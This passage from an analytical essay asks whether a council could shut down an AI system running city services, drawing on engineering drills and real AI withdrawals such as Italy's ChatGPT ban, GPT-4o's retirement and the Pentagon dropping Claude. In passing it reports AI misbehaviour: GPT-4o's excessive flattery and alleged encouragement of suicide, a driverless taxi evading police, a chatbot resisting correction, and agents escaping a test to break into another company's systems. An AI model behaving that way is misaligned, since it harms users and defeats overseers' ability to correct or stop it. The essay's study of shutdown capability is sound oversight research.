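The formula assumes that the device is no more likely to fail as it ages, that each test finds every fault, and that repairs make the device as good as new. Real tests miss some faults. *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) mentions tests that don't check whether a valve closes fully, or that take place outside normal operating conditions. If yearly tests found only nine in ten of the switch's faults, the rest would build up, and over 40 years the switch would be broken about 4 per cent of the time instead of 0.9 per cent.

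Someone also has to know how often a safety control fails. In one of Green and Bell's examples, engineers estimate the failure rate from 750 devices that had a total of 14 dangerous failures over ten years. A city with a single steward would not have enough data to do this alone. Four hundred cities with the same steward could pool their test results, although their pipes and hospitals would differ.

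The most important assumption behind testing on fixed dates is that the surrounding system hasn't changed. In year 20, the switch may still cut the steward's connection exactly as it did in year 1. But by then the city may have built a district that nobody can supply by hand, and the vendor may have started a second copy of the steward in another data centre. A real shutdown would then go badly even though the switch had passed its test. Formulas for random faults can't predict this, because the changes result from people's decisions. The council would need to test after every major change as well as on fixed dates.

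Sabotage doesn't happen at a steady rate either. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes malware built to reprogram the controllers that would shut a Saudi petrochemical plant down safely in an emergency. Investigators found it in 2017 only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### Pilots who carry on landing

A working control still needs somebody to use it. Airlines tell their pilots to break off a landing if the aircraft isn't stable by a set height, for example because it is coming in too fast. The pilot then climbs away and tries again, a manoeuvre called a go-around. About 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, and *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that only about 3 per cent of those end in the required go-around. An earlier article from the Flight Safety Foundation traces similar figures to studies by Airbus and the US Federal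 Aviation Administration.

To find out why, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots and 128 airline managers. The pilots had a poor sense of the risks of landing accidents and thought the rules unrealistic for everyday flying. The managers seemed to take little interest. Of the 880 people who opened the managers' survey, only 164 finished it.

The pilots had some reason to doubt the rules. Most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, and crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous result, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis think pilots should go around only when landing would be riskier, and they think existing guidance may require go-arounds on some approaches that carry very little risk. But a pilot who ignores the rule and lands safely will find it easier to ignore the next time.

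A council could fall into the same habit. Suppose a by-law requires a shutdown whenever the steward's error rate passes a set limit. If the first few breaches are harmless, councillors will learn to wait and see. Blajev and Curtis suggest that automatic cockpit warnings could be the most effective remedy, because they leave less to the pilot's judgement. They also want managers to investigate every unstable landing without punishing the crew. The city could have an outside auditor report each breach, and require the council to explain in public whenever it decides to keep the steward running.

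### A button in plain view

Stopping an escalator is much easier than abandoning a landing, because the danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and a sudden halt rarely hurts anyone. Yet in a case Perez describes at Davis station, near Boston, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. The man died ten days later. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, about 12 people walked past before anyone called the emergency services.

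The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. In June, passers-by stopped an escalator that had trapped someone by their loose clothing, and City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that the person was unhurt. At the end of July, the Davis escalator caught another rider. The person just ahead hit the button, and the rider suffered a hand injury (WHDH, 2026). The campaign may have helped, but so may the news coverage of the death, and two cases are too few to show that riders in general now behave differently. The February case may also have been unusual, since Perez cites research that found at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts.

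Measures that prevent misuse of a stop button can also keep people from using it in an emergency. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons, for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. A council might likewise keep its AI steward's shutdown procedure secret to protect it from hackers, and leave the official on duty unaware that it exists.

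Unlike the riders at Davis station, who were strangers with no particular duty to act, councillors would have that duty and could practise it. But they would also have to decide based on evidence that is harder to interpret, and pressing their switch could cause far more damage than stopping an escalator.

### Blackouts, generators and sextants

Power grid operators have to prepare for a total blackout that they hope never happens. Most large power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps and controls run on it. After a blackout, operators begin with a few "black start" plants, such as hydroelectric dams or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. They use these to power a line to a larger station and start it. Then they reconnect customers one group at a time, so that demand doesn't exceed supply and bring the grid down again.

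North American rules require grid operators to test each black start plant at least once every three years by starting it without help from the grid. Operators practise the remaining steps of restoring power in training and use computer models to check that the plan should work, because a full rehearsal would mean blacking out a whole region. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, operators restored most of it by the next morning, with France and Morocco helping Spain. A city whose neighbours all relied on the same AI steward might not have such help.

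American hospitals typically run their emergency generators under load for half an hour every month and for four hours every three years. These tests find flat batteries and stuck switches, but they can miss faults that appear only in a real emergency. When Hurricane Sandy struck New York in October 2012, Bellevue Hospital had generators on its thirteenth floor, well above the flood, but their fuel pumps were in the basement, which filled with water. A test on a dry day would not have revealed this problem. Staff and soldiers carried fuel up the stairs, and the hospital eventually had to move its patients out.

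The US Navy let a fallback lapse and then rebuilt part of it. Sailors can find their position by measuring the height of the sun or stars with a sextant, but the Naval Academy largely stopped teaching this after satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary. It brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. The Navy could do this fairly easily because civilian ships' officers still had to learn the skill for their ocean licences, so there were teachers and textbooks. A sextant is accurate only to a mile or two, but that is enough to cross an ocean. A few hours of lessons don't make anyone an expert, though, and bringing them back doesn't show how well a fleet would manage if the satellites failed.

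If a city's dispatchers were the last people anywhere who could balance a water network by hand, the city would have no one else to teach the skill. A licence that required it might keep some potential teachers employed.

### When the test causes the accident

Service gets worse during a drill. With the values used earlier for the steward and good dispatchers, a day without the steward would cost about 27,000, plus the trouble of switching over and back. If the value of the dispatchers' work had fallen from 90 million a year to 40 million, the same day would cost about 164,000. Putting off drills therefore makes them more expensive, which gives a council more reason to put them off again.

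A drill can also be dangerous. The disaster at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine began during a test of a safety measure. If the station lost outside power, its diesel generators would need about a minute to start powering the cooling pumps. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine could power the pumps during that minute as it slowed down. Earlier attempts had failed.

On 25 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl began to lower the power of reactor 4 for another attempt at a safety test and disconnected its emergency cooling system. The grid controller in Kyiv then asked them to keep supplying electricity, which delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to an unprepared night shift. The reactor's power fell far below the planned level, and to raise it the operators withdrew most of the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction. They went ahead with the test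 anyway. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite sections of the rods briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

The shutdown button at Chernobyl worked in ordinary conditions but made things worse in the conditions created by a safety test. Soviet officials at first blamed the operators, but an international review in 1992 put more weight on the reactor's design. Engineers at a plant in Lithuania had noticed the problem with the control rods in 1983. A city rehearsing the shutdown of its AI steward could reduce the danger by leaving its other protections on and agreeing beforehand when to call off the drill. A long delay or a change of shift should probably be enough reason to stop.

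Most cities would start with partial drills, such as running one district by hand for a day. These are safer than a full shutdown, and they find real faults, like a missing password or a valve that nobody can turn. But a district running a drill can borrow staff from the rest of the city, and in a full shutdown every district would need those staff at once. The steward is also still balancing everything around the district during a drill.

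Even full drills give limited evidence. If a city held one every year and all ten in a decade succeeded, the true chance of failure could still be as high as one in four. At that rate, ten straight successes would happen about 6 per cent of the time. Staff who know the date of a drill can also prepare for it, so the result may not show how they would perform without warning.

### Proving the fallback first

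Some proposals would require operators to show that people can manage without an AI system before it takes over anything critical. One version would have them run the service for 72 hours without AI, under realistic stress. Perez proposes a related legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services running at a defined minimum level whenever an AI system stops. A hospital, for example, might have to be able to decide which patients need treatment first. American rules already require such institutions to plan for emergencies and recovery, but Perez finds none that requires them to be able to deliver their services without AI.

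A good time for the first test is before the handover, when the dispatchers still do the job every day and can pass easily. Their results would also give later councils a baseline. But the first test provides little evidence about whether people could do the job in year 30, when most of those dispatchers will have retired. If nobody repeats the test, nobody will know whether the fallback still works, as with the switch that went untested for 40 years, and human skill may fade faster than a wire corrodes.

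Seventy-two hours would cover a software failure or a short cyberattack. A council that had rejected its steward for bias would need months to replace it. People can get through three days by working overtime and postponing maintenance, but they can't keep that up for months.

The level of service the city must maintain during a test matters as much as the test's length. A low minimum would keep people alive during a shutdown, but even if the city passed every test, the council would still put up with a lot from the steward before ordering a shutdown.

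In a desert city that people could never run by hand, strictly applying a high minimum would rule out an AI steward, even one that saved lives. A regulator could accept a simpler automatic system as the fallback, such as pumps on a fixed timetable, provided that it didn't depend on the steward or share its faults.

Enforcement would get harder with time. Before the handover, the regulator can refuse permission and the city carries on as it was. If the city fails a retest in year 15, suspending the steward would put the water supply at risk, because the city has just shown that it can't deliver water on its own. The regulator would need penalties that keep the water running. It could bar the city from giving the steward new work, or require the city to return services to human staff one at a time until it passed.

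## What happened when AI systems in use were withdrawn

A drill shows whether people can manage without a system for a day or two, on a date they know in advance. Governments and companies have also withdrawn AI systems that people were using, sometimes within hours. Some of these withdrawals are natural experiments, which nobody arranged for research but which let researchers compare people who lost access with people who kept it. The systems were chatbots and the models behind them. None ran an essential service such as a waterworks, and nearly everyone who lost access could switch to a similar system.

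### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, four months after OpenAI launched it. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train the system. In response, OpenAI told users more about how it handled their data, gave them a way to object, and added an age check. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

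The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to measure how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. They used data from GitHub, a website that stores programmers' code and keeps a public, timed record of much of their activity there. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), in a draft finished before the ban ended, reported that Italian output fell by about 50 per cent for two working days and then recovered. That figure covered only releases (finished versions of a program for others to download) by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day about 2.4 per cent of these users published a release, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear fall.

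Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) reached a different conclusion in their revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians resolved fewer reported bugs and requests. For two working days, less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT may have been giving these programmers faulty code that took a long time to fix, or it may just have distracted them.

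A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found the reverse. It followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole ban. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4 per cent, most among the less experienced, and their use of languages new to them by 8.4 per cent. Bonabi and colleagues think the earlier study missed this because four days is too short a window for software, which takes weeks of design, testing and feedback. The two teams also measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly recorded whether a programmer did anything on a given day, which would miss someone who worked every day but got less done.

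Over about twenty working days, a loss of 6.4 per cent comes to a little more than one day's work per programmer. The average includes people who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of the programmers had been using it, those users would have lost about a quarter of their output on average.

The ban was also easy to get around. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, kept working. Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, jumped within days, though many employers don't allow VPNs. A ban that nobody could evade would probably have done more damage.

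Because the ban did so little damage, the Italian authority could keep it in place until OpenAI made changes. A city council could probably do the same with an AI steward in its fourth month, because the dispatchers it replaced would still remember how to do their jobs.

### When chatbots go down

Accidental outages are common enough for researchers to study many at once. Wu's registry in *AIDA* (2026) lists 709 disruptions since January 2025, each lasting between an hour and a day, at 17 companies that make AI models. Nobody orders an outage, and the company usually ends it as fast as it can.

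Stock trading slows a little when ChatGPT fails. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that investors traded less during outages, especially in shares of companies that had just published news. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts the fall at roughly 6 per cent on the New York Stock Exchange across eight major outages in 2023. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) reports that the volume traded by small private investors fell by 5.6 per cent. Cheng told Lee that it was unwarranted to fear that one tool's failure would shut down the market, because large institutions use several, but added that different models can still mislead people in the same way.

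Wu's own study looked at programs that trade automatically on Ethereum, a blockchain whose public records show when someone installs a trading program and what it does. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of operators releasing a new program fell by a third. It was a third below normal again two days later, then seemed to rebound as people finished delayed work. Over four days the total fell by about 15 per cent, although the true effect could have been close to zero. Programs that were already running kept trading as usual, because they have to react within seconds and so don't query a chatbot before trading.

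This suggests that a steward would be easier to stop if it planned ahead and simple controllers carried out the plan. If the steward wrote a weekly timetable for the pumps, the water would keep flowing after a shutdown, and the city would have some time to find a replacement before the timetable became badly out of date. If an equally capable steward adjusted the pumps every minute, the pressure could drop almost at once.

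People may also keep some of what an AI system has taught them. Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support staff who used an AI assistant that suggested replies. Staff who had used it for several months kept their faster pace during outages, probably because they had learned good answers from it. This is more encouraging than the trials in which students copied solutions and then did worse alone, but answering customers' questions is easier to learn by example than running a power grid.

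For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy chatbot users in South Korea to work without chatbots for four days and keep a diary. The participants put off tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing, and misjudged how long things would take. One said she would not have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment due that week. But some participants got better help from colleagues than they had from a chatbot, and several felt that the work was more their own.

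The study deliberately recruited people who depended on chatbots, and most were students or in their twenties, so it can't show how common these reactions are. But it does show why a short outage like this four-day one could make a permanent shutdown look either easier or harder than it would be. Somebody who expects a chatbot back on Friday can leave the hard work until then, so the outage does little lasting damage. After a permanent shutdown, the postponed work would pile up, but people would also have a much stronger reason to find another way of doing it.

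### GPT-4o and the people who wanted it back

The most emotional reaction to a withdrawal came when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and became the model that most ChatGPT users talked to. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning.

Some users complained that routines they had built around GPT-4o no longer worked. Others wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner, and that GPT-5 seemed cold. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised within about a day to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and soon did. He also said the company would give plenty of notice before retiring it. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o and found both practical reliance and emotional attachment. She concluded that users' anger at having no choice helped turn private complaints into an organised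 protest.

GPT-5 did better on most tests and was available in the same app at the same price. But these users were attached to GPT-4o's manner, which a more capable model could not replace. In Emerson's terms, they had no other source for what they wanted.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had used feedback from GPT-4o users to let people adjust the warmth of newer models. The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates how many people wanted to keep GPT-4o, since free users couldn't select it. Even so, it probably represented several hundred thousand people, because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

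The second attempt to retire GPT-4o was easier because users had two weeks' notice, newer models were closer to what they wanted, and most people had stopped using the model in the six months since the first attempt. OpenAI had other reasons to retire it. In April 2025 the company had reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and bereaved families had since sued, alleging that the model had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves.

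If those allegations are right, some of the people most attached to GPT-4o may have been among those it harmed. The same could happen with a steward that residents talk to every day. A council that asked residents whether to shut the steward down would hear from people who would miss it, and might struggle to tell whether it had served them well or skilfully flattered them. Because residents can vote, the council would also find their protests harder to ignore than OpenAI found those of its users.

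### The Pentagon's seven months

In February 2026 the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over how the military could use them. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Ma (2026), in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, reports that on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others that were using its products six months to stop. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its products.

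Within days, the Treasury said it was dropping Claude, and the State Department switched its in-house chatbot to an OpenAI model. The Pentagon had a harder task because Anthropic had been the only AI company cleared for classified work until shortly before the order, when Elon Musk's xAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms. The defence contractor Palantir had also built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence.

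Some military users and contractors resisted the change because they thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and some expected the government to reverse the ban. Any replacement also had to pass security checks before it could run on classified networks, which people who knew the systems expected to take months. In June, more than three months into the six-month period, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

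The Pentagon missed its end-of-August deadline. On 10 September Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved, that Maven had switched months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, in a story that Prensa Libre carried in Spanish (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The withdrawal had taken about seven months.

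Accounts of the delay differ. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) said in its headline that nobody had explained it. In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) attributed it to the number of systems that contained Claude.

Meanwhile, two courts disagreed about the government's wider campaign against Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the supply-chain label and the order to all federal agencies. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but ruled that it could not turn a contract dispute into a campaign against the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting in a separate case under a different law (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, Federal Times, 2026). *Anthropic loses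 legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Neither ruling took away the Pentagon's legal power to drop Claude, which it held throughout. It spent the seven months finding, approving and installing replacements.

It is hard to know what the military lost. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. Both men had an interest in calling the move a success, since Palantir sells the ability to switch between models and Michael was responsible for the switch. A less enthusiastic official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes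 with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. But that official was comparing Claude with a general-purpose military platform that lacked many features, so the gap may have had little to do with the loss of Claude.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's second action against Anthropic took effect much faster. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted.

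On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. The government cited a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do similar things. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic complied that day, although no dedicated AI law specified who could order such a stop.

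Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not target. A city whose steward ran every service as one program would likewise struggle to shut down only some of them.

The government loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the method that had worried officials, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

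The damage seems to have been small, though nobody has published a measurement of it. Older Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned of interruptions for companies that had connected their software to Fable 5, especially if that software automatically adopted the newest model. It also warned that switching to another model might require fresh checks on data handling and quality. But few companies could have reorganised much of their work around Fable 5 in three days.

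At about the same time, OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI objected, but no member of the public yet relied on the model.

### Why one took hours and the other took months

| System | Who decided | Time in use | Time to withdraw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data protection authority | 4 months | About a day | Returned after 4 weeks, with changes |
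| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | 15 months | Same day | Returned for subscribers within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | 21 months | 2 weeks' notice | Retired from ChatGPT |
| Claude at the Pentagon | President and defence secretary | Over a year | About 7 months | Other companies' models took over |
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department | 3 days | Hours | Returned after 19 days, with a new filter |

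The Fable 5 and Pentagon cases may differ because people at the Pentagon had more time to build their work around Claude. The civilian agencies' experience gives this some support. They received the same order on the same day, but those that used Claude in a simple chatbot could replace it within days.

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o in a day, even though people had been using it for 15 months. It could do this because a company can turn off its own service quickly, however many people depend on it. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5. The Pentagon, however, wanted its work to continue, so it kept Claude running until other models could take over.

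The 90 minutes is therefore how long it takes to stop a system, while the seven months is how long it takes to replace one. If Anthropic had cut the Pentagon off in February, Claude would also have disappeared from its networks within hours, and intelligence analysts would have had to work without it. Nobody knows how much harm that would have done. The government evidently wanted to avoid a sudden cutoff, since Trump threatened to use the full power of the presidency if the company failed to comply. Anthropic had already said it would help with a smooth handover.

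The substitutes also differed. A company that lost Fable 5 could often send the same requests to Opus 4.8 through the same supplier and connection, whereas the Pentagon had to bring in other suppliers and clear their models to handle classified information. Part of the Pentagon's delay came from security rules that would have applied to any new software, regardless of how much anyone depended on the old software.

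The orders also had different aims. The June order concerned a specific weakness, so Anthropic could get its models back by fixing the weakness. In February the government wanted to end its relationship with a supplier whose terms it rejected, and it set the six-month timetable itself. Organisations often take as long as they are given, so the Pentagon might have finished sooner with a shorter deadline, but with more disruption.

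Some of the delay may have come from people waiting to see whether the ban would last. Suppose an office needed 100 hours to move its work off Claude and saw a 40 per cent chance of the government reversing the ban. By waiting, it could expect to save 40 hours, as long as it would still have time to move later. A city's staff would have the same reason to wait if the council voted narrowly to replace its steward and the opposition promised to bring the steward back after the next election.

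The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap came from time in use or from integration. They do show that an authority can keep relying on a system for months after officially condemning its supplier. The Pentagon called Anthropic a risk to national security in February and was still using Claude in September. Officials may never have believed that Claude itself was dangerous, since the dispute was about contract terms. But a council that found serious bias in its steward could similarly have to let it keep allocating hospital beds while the city looked for a replacement.

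### Threats that worked and one that didn't

The Italian case and the June order suggest that cutting off an AI system can quickly change its maker's behaviour. OpenAI changed its privacy practices within four weeks, and Anthropic built a new filter in less than three. In both cases, the people who lost access could manage without the system for a while, and its maker wanted to regain customers across a whole country or the whole world.

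The Pentagon's threats failed. Before the February order, Hegseth had warned Anthropic that it could lose a $200 million contract and had raised the possibility of using emergency production law to force it to hand over an unrestricted version of Claude. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied that the company could not in good conscience agree. Anthropic was refusing to loosen its safeguards, which is very different from a vendor defending a biased steward. But in any dispute, a customer's leverage is limited by how important it is to the supplier. If one of the richest customers in the world couldn't change a supplier's terms by threatening to leave, a single city probably couldn't either, unless many other cities joined it.

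### When there is no rival to switch to

Rival AI systems made all these withdrawals easier. If Michael is right that users preferred the new models, the Pentagon's substitute was at least as good as Claude, and nearly all the loss came from switching. A city with no other system able to run its waterworks would face the loss from switching and also get worse service for as long as it had to rely on out-of-practice dispatchers.

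The Pentagon took seven months, even though it also had advantages that such a city would lack: an enormous budget, several companies competing to replace Claude, and an old system that kept working during the search. A city might install new software faster, because it has no military secrets to protect. But a city that had to train people instead of buying another model would probably need longer than seven months, and if the steward was doing serious harm, the city might not want to leave it running in the meantime.

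Michael said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, and it now uses several. This reduces its dependence on any one supplier, but not on AI itself. According to Stan, Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. Sankar was promoting his company's product, so he may have overstated the savings. But if the comparison is even roughly right, the Pentagon could replace Claude with Grok far more easily than it could replace AI with people. If all the leading models shared a fault, switching between them would not solve the problem.

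The people who lost a chatbot could also still do their own jobs. Italian programmers could write code without ChatGPT, and investors could read company reports themselves, which helps explain why the measured losses were only around 6 per cent. If a steward does the whole job, nobody is there to carry on more slowly after it is shut down, so 6 per cent is a poor guide to what the city would lose.

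As with disused reserve powers, the known cases probably over-represent attempts that someone expected to succeed. The Italian regulator blocked a four-month-old chatbot, and the Commerce Department stopped a model that the public had used for three days. The government allowed six months for withdrawing a system that mattered more to the military. If officials have decided to leave an AI system alone because they couldn't do without it, that decision will not appear in any list of withdrawals.

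## What incident records and laws show about stopping AI

The withdrawals of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Claude are well known because someone acted, but far more often an AI system that causes harm keeps running. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, studied about 1,400 reported incidents to find out how often anything stopped the system, and what was missing when nothing did. Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies to see who could order a stop.

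### Eight in ten kept running

The cases come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses that listed 1,480 incidents by May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer the questions for the other 1,400. Each model read a summary of every incident and up to eight reports about it, without seeing the other's answers. The AI was incidental to the harm in 187 cases, which left 1,213.

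In 972 of these cases, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. In the other 241 cases, an organisation usually stopped the system. Companies withdrew their own products 76 times, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. A technical cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

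The 80 per cent figure depends on what the study counts as a stop. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study doesn't count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete. Yet it does count Uber's suspension of driverless testing after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The database also lists things that went wrong, so a system that somebody stopped in time may never appear in it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how likely a city council would be to stop a bad steward.

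### Missing authority and missing switches

The models also classified each case by whether anyone could have stopped the system. In 340 of the 972 cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. In 506 of those, the technical means existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use them or to make somebody else do so. In the remaining 126, someone would have had to invent or build the means.

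| | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems, any harm | 5 | 30 |

The last row, which overlaps with the others, covers systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, as a city's steward would. For these, what was missing was nearly always technology, so the figure of 506 is a poor guide to the city, where the council already has legal authority. The 35 agentic cases aren't a much better guide, because most involved vehicles and robots.

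In 80 per cent of cases, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez settled most disagreements with rules registered in advance, then reviewed 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five of them. A more serious weakness is a rule that classed the harm from deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as a legal gap. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases classed as legal gaps. Excluding those 331 leaves 175 legal gaps and 126 technical ones, and lowers the legal share from 80 to 58 per cent. Perez accepts that a reader who gave more weight to the difficulty of screening such content would class many of these cases as technical.

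The AI rarely resisted in the recorded incidents. Perez found two examples: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept raising the same political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. But half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, when few systems could have resisted in any sophisticated way. The data also end before July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems.

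### Would a stop that cost too much show up?

The study probably couldn't detect cases in which people had a way to stop a system but didn't use it because of the harm a shutdown would do. It counts a stop as available if some person or institution could have activated it, whatever the effect on the people relying on the system. By this test, a council that could halt its steward only by cutting off its own water has a stop available. The study measures formal control, which may be why it found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle.

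If that council left a biased steward running, its case would count among the 340 unused stops. So would a case where the operator never noticed the harm, or noticed and didn't care. The published codes don't record why nobody acted.

A stop withheld because of cost could also look like a legal gap. The models coded 273 of the 972 cases differently because it was unclear whether a stop counted as available when, for instance, a company could have switched off its own system but had no duty to. The same problem arises with COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Investigators documented its errors and racial bias, and Perez classes it as a legal gap because no institution had the job of suspending it. But Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge in 2016 and let judges keep using the software at sentencing, with warnings. The court apparently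 could have ended that use, and the coding can't show whether it held back partly because judges had come to rely on COMPAS.

Many harms that people tolerate would never enter the database. A newspaper will report a robot hitting a child, but probably not a hospital queue that is slightly longer in one district than in another.

In the study, people stopped 18 per cent of the non-agentic systems, 23 per cent of those that assisted a human decision, and 32 per cent of the agentic ones. Perez can't tell whether autonomous machines are more dangerous or people are warier of them. Another possibility is that stopping the agentic systems caused less disruption. Few passengers needed Uber's test fleet, for example, or that of Pony.ai, which had its Californian permit suspended by regulators in 2021. To check this, researchers would have to record how many people relied on each system and what alternatives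 they had.

### Europe's stop button

Only seven of the forty instruments that Perez surveyed contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those apply to an AI system in operation. The other four apply to a service or a customer's use of it. A Californian law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labels that mark content as AI-generated.

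The best-known provision is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. It requires suppliers to let a human overseer interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it "in a safe state". A separate article requires an organisation that uses such a system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, but no public authority has the power to operate the stop control itself.

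The Act doesn't define a safe state, and a railway disaster that Perez describes shows how shutting down a machine can make it more dangerous. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, using too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. Without the engine to maintain pressure, the air brakes slowly released. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. A steward that stopped with the city's valves in the wrong position could likewise cause harm hours after a shutdown that seemed to have worked.

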